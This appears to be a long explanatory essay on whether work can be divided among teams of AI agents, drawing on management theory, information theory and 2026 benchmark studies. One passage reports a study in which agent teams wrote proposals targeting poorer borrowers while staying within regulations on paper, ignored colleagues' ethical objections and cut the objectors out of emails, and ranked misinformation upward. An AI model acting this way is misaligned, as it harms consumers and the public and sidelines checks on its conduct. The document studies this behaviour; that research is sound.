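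Unlike human managers, AI developers can copy the lead agent. A copy has the same weights (the numbers set in training, which hold the model's skills), so it already has whatever abilities the lead can't explain. If it also gets the full transcript, including the lead's reasoning, it can reconstruct the lead's state exactly, because a standard language model computes that state from the weights and the text. For handoffs between agents, this answers most of Polanyi's argument that people know more than they can tell. Cognition does something similar when one model asks a stronger one for advice. Yan found that sending selected extracts could leave the stronger model badly informed, and that sending the whole context was a reasonable solution.

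Copying context has its own drawbacks. If twenty workers each start with a copy of a 100,000-token transcript, their contexts hold 2 million tokens in total before they do any work, and each worker starts with the reduced accuracy of a long context. This loses much of the benefit that Ho and Denain hoped to get from separate contexts. The copy also includes only what happened before the workers separated. After that, each worker makes decisions that the others can't see, which is how the second version of Flappy Bird goes wrong.

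A transcript also leaves out whatever the lead never saw. Yan's advisers would make up theories about a file that the first model hadn't opened, instead of telling it to open the file. Much of an organisation's knowledge isn't in any file. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a way for different employees' agents to share what they learn, says that agents' records capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge. According to *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), recent work identifies undocumented business rules and conventions as a limit on programming agents, though other work finds that language models can extract some useful tacit knowledge by observing experts. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models can't currently reach.

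Most of these gaps affect a single agent as much as a team. If nobody has told the lead about the factory, keeping the job in one context won't help. Tacit knowledge of this kind is a reason to keep people involved, but it is weak evidence about whether the agents' share of the work can be divided.

Hayek's argument also partly supports dividing work. He wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, and he thought they could learn most of what they needed to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it now costs more. A market divides an enormous job among people who share very little context, but few projects inside a firm have anything that works as well as a price.

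### Requirements that belong to the whole

Some requirements apply to the finished product and can't be met by any one part. Brooks thought the most important of these in software was conceptual integrity, which means that a system reflects a single set of design ideas. He compared Reims cathedral, where eight generations of builders kept to one plan, with cathedrals whose Norman and Gothic parts clash, even though each part may be fine on its own.

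Brooks learned this from OS/360. The manager in charge of its design had ten good people and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise be idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150, but they still finished three months late, and he estimated that the incoherent result added a year to debugging.

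Ethical conduct is also required of a job as a whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested what happens to it when agents divide the work. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, set 12 simulated tasks. In ten, a consultancy of agents with different roles exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among coders. A single agent using the same model also did every task. The consultancy tasks came from real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so the profitable option was usually improper. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models on.

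With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans and pointed out that its most profitable customers were often poorer households that kept refinancing and paying late fees. The single agent refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. The team proposed finding them through low-income postcodes and offering automatic refinancing, with paperwork to satisfy regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

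Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a high score for ethics. But when the researchers left out refusals, about 78 per cent of the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks remained. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

One of the programming tasks was to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views, with little misinformation among them. In one run, a team member wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that moved suspect articles up the list. Neither could see the other's part. The code would have made sense in a tool that sends doubtful articles to fact-checkers, but here 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation. The single agent's figure was 20 per cent, which also missed the target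 of 5 per cent.

That run is close to a real instance of the Flappy Bird example, but missing context doesn't explain everything that Shen and colleagues observed. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical objections by email. Others ignored the objections and dropped the objectors from later emails. In another run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own algorithm was more balanced. These agents had the relevant information and didn't act on it. The missing requirement was also short enough to include in every brief, unlike the contents of 400 emails.

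The results also depend heavily on the model. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams, in GPT-4.1's case because the single agent also scored low on ethics. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a task about treating sepsis in intensive care. The teams' business advantage also nearly disappeared, perhaps because both scores largely reflected whether the agents were willing to do what the client wanted. On the news task, however, single agents and teams both became more careful with Opus 4.5, and the gap between them stayed the same.

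## The view that tools and training decide how far work divides

On some of Shen and colleagues' tasks, most of the teams' ethics penalty disappeared when a newer model replaced an older one. Results like this suggest a third view, that how far a task can be divided depends on the interfaces, tools and skills available to whoever divides it. If so, the fraction of tasks that can be divided depends on the tools available at the time.

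### Two ways to divide one program

The classic example comes from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which divides a program that makes a keyword index in two different ways. The program reads lines of text, such as book titles, and makes extra copies of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "The Mythical Man-Month" also becomes "Mythical Man-Month The" and "Man-Month The Mythical". The program then prints all the copies in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project for several groups.

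Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program by following a flowchart. One module (a part of the program assigned to one group) reads the lines into memory, another rotates them, a third sorts them, and a fourth prints them. All of them work directly on the stored lines, so every group has to know how the lines are stored. The program saves space by packing four characters into each unit of memory. If someone switches to storing one character per unit because it's faster, every module has to change.

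In his alternative, only a line-storage module depends on the storage format. Other modules can call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line 40, without using any details of how the line is stored. A programmer who changes the format then has to rewrite only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding, because each module hides a design decision from all the others.

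Both versions can use the same algorithms, and the finished programs could be identical. But the flowchart version requires the groups to design the storage formats together before they work separately, and Parnas expected this to be a major part of the work. With information hiding, they mainly have to agree on the names of some commands and the data each command takes. The same program therefore needs much more shared context under the flowchart division. A lead agent that makes each step a subtask is dividing the work this way.

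Parnas reported that a class of undergraduates had successfully used the information-hiding version, but he didn't time the two versions or count errors. Even in this small program, he found a mistake in his own interface, which specified the order of the rotated lines. The other modules didn't need to know that order, and specifying it ruled out some reasonable designs. The program would also run slowly, because its modules constantly called each other, unless programmers had a special tool to merge the code.

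Dividing a project takes work that somebody has to pay for. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then both at Harvard Business School, made this point in *Design Rules* (2000), their study of the computer industry. Design rules are the decisions that everyone on a project must follow, such as the commands for the line-storage module. Designers have to work out these rules before the others can work separately, and to do that they need to know a lot about how the parts will interact.

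Suppose a job takes one agent 40 hours, and good design rules would let eight agents do it in 5. If the rules take 10 hours to work out, the team finishes after 15 hours. If they take 35 hours, the team saves no time. But a second job under the same rules takes only 5 hours, so a firm that does this job every week should work out the rules even if they would save no time on a single job.

### Parallelization technology

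Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to research as a whole in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. But he points out that two research teams that do the same things produce the same blueprint twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

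Standard growth models allow for some of this loss, often through the exponent lambda. But in these models each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there are, so enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

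The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. Software for running teams of agents is another example. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits how much research gets done:

effective research input = min(raw inputs, parallelization technology)

Suppose existing tools can make use of 1,000 researchers. Going from 500 to 1,000 researchers doubles the effective input, but going from 1,000 to a million adds nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than the tools have. Automated research could make researchers abundant, and tools would then be the tighter limit.

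He sees two bottlenecks in AI research, which closely match order dependence and information dependence. The first is the serial depth of experiments, because many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordinating the researchers' thinking. A million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and spread out over the promising directions.

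Trammell expects a switch from human to AI researchers to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, because copies of a model are easy to brief. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

What happens after AI takes over its own research then depends partly on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the standard models' predictions still hold, including any prediction of an explosion in which progress keeps accelerating. If it improves more slowly than those inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth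 rate once without continuing to raise it.

Nobody knows which of these cases applies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Improvements get harder to find even for one agent, so the experiment has to separate that effect from the losses caused by working in parallel. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much better coordination tools raise that size.

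### Training agents to work together

Some of the most important of these tools may be skills that the models learn. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they would build a company. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he now says he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work too. OpenAI's Codex started three agents when he asked it for post ideas, and thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences.

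Mollick thinks organising is easier for agents than for people because much of management exists to deal with human problems. People have their own goals, they forget or refuse to share what they know, and communicating with them takes a lot of effort. But he doesn't know how well agents that organise themselves can handle the long, dull work that takes up most of an organisation's time. Ho and Denain's claim is mostly about that kind of work.

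Developers have had to train models to work together. OpenAI now trains some of its models among other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher working on this training, called it "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown attributes the improvement in teamwork mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful, so it is hard to tell how much the training among other agents contributed.

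Brown also claims only modest benefits from teams of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown wouldn't give even 10 per cent of the credit to using many agents. Xu Chao (2026), summarising an interview with Brown for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Brown doesn't expect speed to grow in proportion to the number of agents, because they lose time to messages, repeated work and separated contexts. Brown sees experiments that must run in sequence as the main limit on AI that improves itself, so he accepts both of Trammell's bottlenecks.

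#### Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned by trial and error when to start workers and what to give them. Moonshot says on its Kimi product site that a lead agent can direct up to 100 workers without roles or a workflow written by people in advance.

Moonshot trained only the lead agent and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as workers. It did this because a team's result is poor evidence of how well each member did. A worker can do well even when the final answer is wrong, and vice versa. Training all the agents at once could also be unstable.

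Early in training, two things can go wrong. The lead may fall back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. If it earns a reward for starting workers, it may start lots of them without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The reward therefore has three parts:

reward = a × (starting workers) + b × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

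The weights a and b shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts.

Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", a measure much like serial depth. Each stage's count is the lead's own steps plus those of the slowest worker, so extra workers reduce it only if they shorten the longest branch. If the lead takes one step to start three workers, which then take 20, 30 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. If the lead had divided the same work evenly, it would count as 31.

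On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the trained team scored 79.0 against 72.7 for a single agent, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, the team scored 78.4 against 60.6. But a single agent that discarded its history to free up context scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, so it achieved about four fifths of the team's gain.

The training tasks also favoured splitting. Moonshot built them around wide searches, problems with several lines of reasoning, long documents and mass downloads, which one agent could hardly finish within the allowed steps. The largest gap in percentage terms, 58.3 against 41.6, was on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks it designed to reward splitting. These results show that a model can learn to split work that is suited to it, but they give little evidence of how common such work is.

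#### Avalon-M1

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Avalon-M1*, because they tried a trained team on a wide range of work. Their company, General Reasoning, trained one model to play every role in a team, with a lead called the CEO and up to eight workers. The agents share files and a message board, and can read each other's full records. Unlike Moonshot, Zarov and colleagues trained all the agents together and gave each the same credit for the team's result. A time limit rewarded parallel work when it got more done before the deadline, and the team lost points for hiring fewer workers than allowed.

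The trained model, Avalon, did better as a team of up to nine agents than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points over all 16. Two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse as teams on 12 of the 16, with the same tools and tasks. Nemotron is a particularly useful comparison because it was built on the same base model as Avalon. These results are the best evidence that how well a task splits depends on training, but Zarov and colleagues note that the other two models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar team software.

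The gains varied a lot between kinds of work. The table gives scores in per cent. In the equal-budget comparison in the last column, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team with up to eight workers.

| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 2 workers | Up to 8 workers | One agent, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
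| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| IMO-ProofBench (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 |

Across the benchmarks where the larger team beat a single agent, giving the single agent as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar average scores in about a third of the time.

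This advantage takes a few minutes to appear. Zarov and colleagues gave a slightly earlier version of the model 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research each of 100 DRACO questions, either alone or with up to eight workers. The team did worse than the single agent at 3 minutes, when planning and hiring used up too much of the time, but did better at 5, 10 and 20 minutes. After time ran out, the lead agent wrote the report alone, with no time limit. The test therefore includes the time needed to start a team but leaves out the time needed to combine its work.

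Training also changed how the teams divided software projects. Early on, 71 per cent of opening plans gave different components to different agents, but by the end 36 per cent did. The share in which one agent owned the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 per cent. That arrangement is close to Brooks's surgical team and to what Yan recommends. The model apparently learned to coordinate partly by splitting up the writing of code less, which supports the view that such work depends on shared context, at least for a model of this ability.

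### Putting a price on dividing a task

No failure has to count against the third view. When a team does badly, a defender can always reply that somebody will eventually find a better interface or train a better lead agent. Nobody can prove that a task will never be divisible, so the claim that it might become divisible doesn't predict anything.

This view becomes testable once it includes how much effort the tools and training take. A defender might claim, for example, that after ten hours spent on interfaces, eight agents can finish a certain kind of job as well as one agent and in half the time. Zarov and colleagues' timed test already has roughly this form. The team took too long to start up when there were 3 minutes of work, but not when there were 5.

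Making work divisible justifies more effort when more jobs benefit. A lead has to plan every job afresh, while design rules can serve every job of the same kind. Training takes far more effort, but everyone who uses the model can benefit. Common kinds of work are therefore likely to become divisible first. Unusual jobs will benefit from training only if the skill carries over to tasks unlike those the model trained on, and Avalon's results on coding suggest that it may not.

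Some waiting times would remain expensive to remove at any level of skill. Hiring more builders doesn't make concrete set faster, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. Where a good simulator could replace the waiting, as in Trammell's robot factory, the price of removing it should include the cost of building the simulator. His proposed experiment could provide such prices for AI research if the researchers recorded their spending on coordination tools as well as the agents' progress.

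## When splitting a task loses more than it saves

Splitting a task among agents can lose information when one agent hands work to another. Sceptics and optimists about teams of agents each have a theorem about this loss. Both theorems are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what an agent does with a long context, which researchers can measure.

### What a message can't contain

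The sceptics' theorem is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything in an agent's context, and M a message that the agent writes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely answers. The inequality is

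I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

In words, a message made from a context can't carry more information about the answer than the context does.

Suppose one of eight suppliers, all equally likely, sent a faulty part. The lead agent's files narrow the list to two, which is 2 bits of information. Its summary leaves out a delivery date, so a worker who reads only the summary can narrow the list to four, which is 1 bit. The worker can't recover the other bit by reasoning longer about the summary. If it phoned a supplier, the inequality would no longer limit it, because it would have information that didn't come from C.

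*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the inequality to argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team. An agent that has C could write the message M itself, ignore everything else, and answer exactly as the reader of M would have, so the best possible use of C can't be worse than the best possible use of M.

They conclude that a single agent does at least as well as multiple agents with the same thinking budget if it uses its context perfectly. The two tie when the message keeps everything relevant, as the disk positions did in MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi. The proof also ignores how much thinking the best use of C would take, so the claim about equal budgets depends on their experiments.

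*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a version of this result for whole networks of agents. Unless the agents bring in new signals from outside, no network can beat a central decision maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. A critic can add information by running the code and seeing it crash, but not by rereading the same prompt. The paper also shows that, under one common way of scoring predictions, the loss from a handoff equals the information about the answer that the full record contains and the message lacks. In the supplier example, this loss is 1 bit.

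Real agents aren't ideal decision makers. Yan found that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it hasn't seen the programming agent's context. An ideal decision maker could ignore the extra context, so it would never do better without it.

The theorem that supports the optimists' case comes from Bohan Tang and colleagues, and Anchan and Sen summarise it. It describes a task by its depth, which is the number of steps, and its width, which makes each step harder. Several agents answer every step, and a selector usually picks a right answer if any agent has one. The team's relative advantage over a single agent grows with both depth and width, and without limit as depth increases. For example, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes ten steps without error in 35 per cent of runs, and fifty steps in 0.5 per cent. Three such agents, with independent errors and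 a perfect selector, complete ten steps without error in 99 per cent of runs and fifty steps in 95 per cent.

But the three agents make three times as many calls, because each attempts every step instead of taking a share of them. Anchan and Sen point out that the theorem concerns independent attempts at each step, with no handoffs and no limit on computing, although people often cite it as a result about splitting tasks. It also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which isn't guaranteed if they are copies of one model.

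### Teams and single agents on the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and were "multi-hop", meaning that each answer depends on several linked facts, as in the search for an earl's paternal grandmother. The budget covered only thinking tokens, not prompts or final answers.

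They compared a single agent with five team designs. In two, a planner divided the question into subtasks, which workers did either in order or in parallel. In the other three, every worker saw the whole question, and the workers either took different roles, such as solver and sceptic, debated each other, or made independent attempts from which a judge chose. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four models and two benchmarks.

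| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Subtasks in order | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Different roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Independent attempts | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher than every team. At 10,000, the designs that showed every agent the whole question had nearly caught up, while the two that divided it were still about 3 to 4 points behind. This is roughly consistent with the inequality, since only those two designs made workers depend on someone else's division of the question.

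The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weaker evidence for teams than it looks. Tran and Kiela write that models do hardly any useful reasoning with so few tokens. Most of the lead also comes from the Gemini models, whose token limits Tran and Kiela found unreliable. Because a team makes several calls, it could do more visible thinking than a single agent under the same nominal limit.

On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the team with ordered subtasks was wrong on 124 questions, while the reverse happened on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes helped, but it also made the team drift away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions, the team had written down the right answer along the way but left it out of its final answer.

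These benchmarks favour the single agent, though. The questions are short, so context degradation hardly matters. Each fact often depends on the one before, and the systems had no tools for finding new information. The result has little bearing on a job like finding the board members of a hundred companies.

To see what happens when an agent can't use its context well, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text before giving it to Qwen3-30B. With 30 per cent of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, the single agent still beat the team with ordered subtasks. At 50 per cent the two were close, and at 70 per cent the team was better. The team didn't overtake the single agent when tokens were deleted, even at the heaviest level, or when irrelevant sentences on similar topics were added. The reversal appeared on one model and one benchmark, under damage much worse than anything in a normal office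 file. It confirms that the single agent's advantage depends on how well it uses its context, but a long, clean document may impair that use in a different way from a scrambled one.

### How much a long context hurts

Anchan and Sen review several direct measurements of how models perform as their context grows. Modarressi and colleagues found that 11 of 13 models fell below half their short-context score by 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3 to 69.7. Du and colleagues found that accuracy drops with length even when a model has found the relevant passage. Hong and colleagues saw declines across 18 models, though the size varied between tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that models get worse over a long series of steps partly because their own earlier mistakes, still in the context, make further mistakes more likely.

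Anchan and Sen then ran their own tests on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, using arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got 5.5 per cent of the problems wrong with no added text and 6.0 per cent wrong with the most, which is no real difference. But it often stopped following an instruction, given at the very top of the prompt, to end with a line in a fixed format. It always included this line when there was no added text, but left it out of 51 of 200 responses at 63,000 tokens. In 47 of those 51, the number was still right.

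The model could still do the arithmetic, but it no longer reported the result in the required format. Software that looks for the answer line would count all 51 responses as failures. Repeating the formatting instruction next to the question would probably help, and takes much less compute than starting a second agent.

The decline was far steeper when each step depended on earlier ones. In a bookkeeping task, the same model got about 2 per cent of transactions wrong with under 2,000 tokens in its context and 68 per cent wrong with more than 36,000. (These figures leave out percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong.) The model wrote more as its context grew, and some of the rise came from it reaching a limit of 512 tokens per step. Without those cases, the failure rate still reached 60 per cent.

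Context degradation is therefore real, but its size depends on the model, the task and what counts as a failure. Newer models may also degrade less. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on a range of applications and found that the benefits of teams shrank as models improved (*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*). They noted that then-leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had become better at long contexts, memory and using tools, which removed some of the reasons for building teams. If this continues, jobs will have to be longer before splitting them improves accuracy.

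### A price for every handoff

Anchan and Sen reconcile the two sides with a simple model that quantifies the tradeoff between long contexts and handoffs. In their model, a single agent's context grows with every step, so each step is more likely to fail than the last, while a handoff resets the context but adds a fixed penalty.

They measure both effects in log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success. A step that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a log-loss of about 0.01. They assume that the task fails if any step fails, and that steps fail independently for a given context length. The steps' chances of success therefore multiply, so their log-losses add, and a task with total log-loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

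Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff summary takes 300. They chose the following numbers to be plausible, without measuring them:

log-loss of a step = 0.002 + 0.000005 × (tokens in context)

log-loss of a handoff = 0.02

At the first transaction, a single agent has 1,400 tokens in its context and a log-loss of 0.009, so it fails about once in 110 attempts. By the fiftieth it has 21,000 tokens and fails about one time in ten. Over 50 transactions its log-losses add up to 2.90, which gives a 5.5 per cent chance of a perfect ledger.

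Suppose a fresh agent handles each transaction. Every agent after the first sees 1,700 tokens (the statement, a summary and one transaction), which gives a log-loss of 0.0105, and each handoff adds 0.02. The total for 50 transactions is about 1.50, which gives a 22 per cent chance of success. The handoffs account for nearly two thirds of that loss, so it helps to have fewer of them. If each agent handles ten transactions, there are four handoffs, the total falls to 1.04, and the chance of success rises to 35 per cent.

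The same sums for other lengths give these chances of a perfect ledger, in per cent.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | Every five | Every ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 75 | 85 | 84 |
| 20 | 57 | 56 | 71 | 67 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 22 | 41 | 35 |
| 100 | under 0.1 | 5 | 16 | 12 |

The single agent beats one-transaction agents on ledgers of up to 21 transactions and loses to them from 22 onwards. Agents that handle five transactions each are already slightly ahead at 10. For long tasks, Anchan and Sen derive a rule for the best number of steps per agent:

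steps per agent ≈ √(2 × handoff loss / extra loss per step)

Here each transaction adds 400 tokens, which adds 0.002 of log-loss to every later step, so the rule gives √20, or about 4.5, steps per agent. If the loss at each handoff were four times as large, each agent should do twice as many steps.

The sceptics' result is the special case in which accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context. If every step had a log-loss of 0.01 regardless of context length, a single agent would complete 50 transactions 61 per cent of the time. Agents that handled one transaction each would complete all 50 only 23 per cent of the time, because the 49 handoffs would add risk without making any step more accurate. But when accuracy does fall as the context grows, splitting can be worthwhile even if the decline eventually levels off. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, agents that do one step each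 never beat a single agent, however long the task, while agents that do two steps each start to beat it at 26 steps. Longer turns need fewer handoffs, so the accuracy gained over several steps can outweigh the loss from each handoff.

The disagreement about whether most real tasks can be split is therefore about how much a typical handoff loses compared with how much an agent's performance degrades over a long context. The case for splitting is weaker if handoffs lose a lot or if performance degrades slowly. The answer can differ between two tasks with the same number of steps, and it can change with the next model.

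### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen also tried this on real ledgers with gpt-oss-20b. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, and holds that set money aside. Some entries referred to earlier ones. A reversal, for example, undid a deposit or withdrawal from three to twelve transactions before and gave only its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or the handoff note.

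They measured how the single agent's errors rose with context, and separately how much a handoff reduced accuracy. To measure the handoff, they had an agent process twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that started from a note. From these results, they calculated that agents doing five transactions each should become more accurate than a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions.

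The split system did beat the single agent at all three depths tested, with 100 ledgers at each. With 20 transactions per ledger, it got the final balance exactly right on 64 per cent of ledgers, against 49 per cent for the single agent. The figures were 18 and 4 per cent at 50 transactions, and 10 and 0 per cent at 100. On a related measure, which left out the fees and also checked that each note carried the balance forward, the split system's calculated success rates were within 9 percentage points of the observed rates.

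This result is encouraging for the model, but the test wasn't very strict. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after all the runs had finished. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the crossover, and their margin of error puts it anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions. The handoff loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

The handoff lost little information because whoever designed the note knew exactly what the next agent might need. The outgoing agent had instructions to write down the balance, every open hold, and the last twelve transactions, and no reversal reached back more than twelve. On a job where nobody knows what the next agent might need, such as drafting the supplier's contract from 400 emails, another 300-token note could lose much more.

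Like MAKER, the split system saved no time, because each agent had to wait for the previous one's note. But suppose the 50 transactions in the example belonged to five independent accounts of ten each. Five agents could then start at once, given only the task statement, and finish in about a fifth of the time. They would have a 41 per cent chance of getting everything right, or 37 per cent if reporting each account to the lead lost as much accuracy as an ordinary handoff.

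#### What an equal budget holds equal

The ledger test gave both systems the same thinking allowance for each transaction, not counting the notes. At 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. At 100, the two generated about the same number. But the single agent reread its growing context at every step, so it processed about 2 million input tokens per ledger, against 200,000 for the split system. Which system used more tokens therefore depends on the length of the ledger and on whether input tokens are counted.

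Tran and Kiela counted thinking tokens, and other researchers count calls to the model or rounds of action. These counts don't measure price, because companies usually charge less for input than for output, and even less for input stored from a previous call. They don't measure time either, and speed was the main advantage of Avalon's teams.

### Large gains on some work and large losses on other work

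*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and MIT, makes a much broader comparison. Its revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of organisation, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In the second they reported to a lead, in the third they debated, and in the fourth they had a lead but also messaged each other directly. Each team had the same maximum total number of rounds as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

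The table shows the single agent's average success rate (%) and how far above or below it the best and worst kinds of team scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | +9.2 | −35 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | +5.6 | −11 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4 | +1.7 | −19.2 |
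| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2 | −2.1 | −14.9 |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −39.1 | −70.0 |

Teams scored 0.3 per cent below single agents on average overall, but this figure means very little because it mixes large gains with large losses and would change with a different choice of benchmarks.

The finance questions divided well. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. In a team, the lead assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything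 useful to do, and the other two used up rounds that the team needed.

The loss of up to 70 per cent comes from splitting a sequential task that a sensible lead would have left to one agent. A team that could choose not to split the task would avoid much of that loss.

The researchers also fitted a statistical formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, and measures of coordination such as messages and duplicated work. In cross-validation, which tests a formula on results it wasn't fitted to, it explained about 37 per cent of the variation (an R-squared of 0.373). A simpler formula with only ability, tools and agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full formula picked the best type of organisation in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the figure is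 a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of work.

One of the study's rules of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table fits this rule only loosely. The best teams gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 63 per cent, and almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34 per cent.

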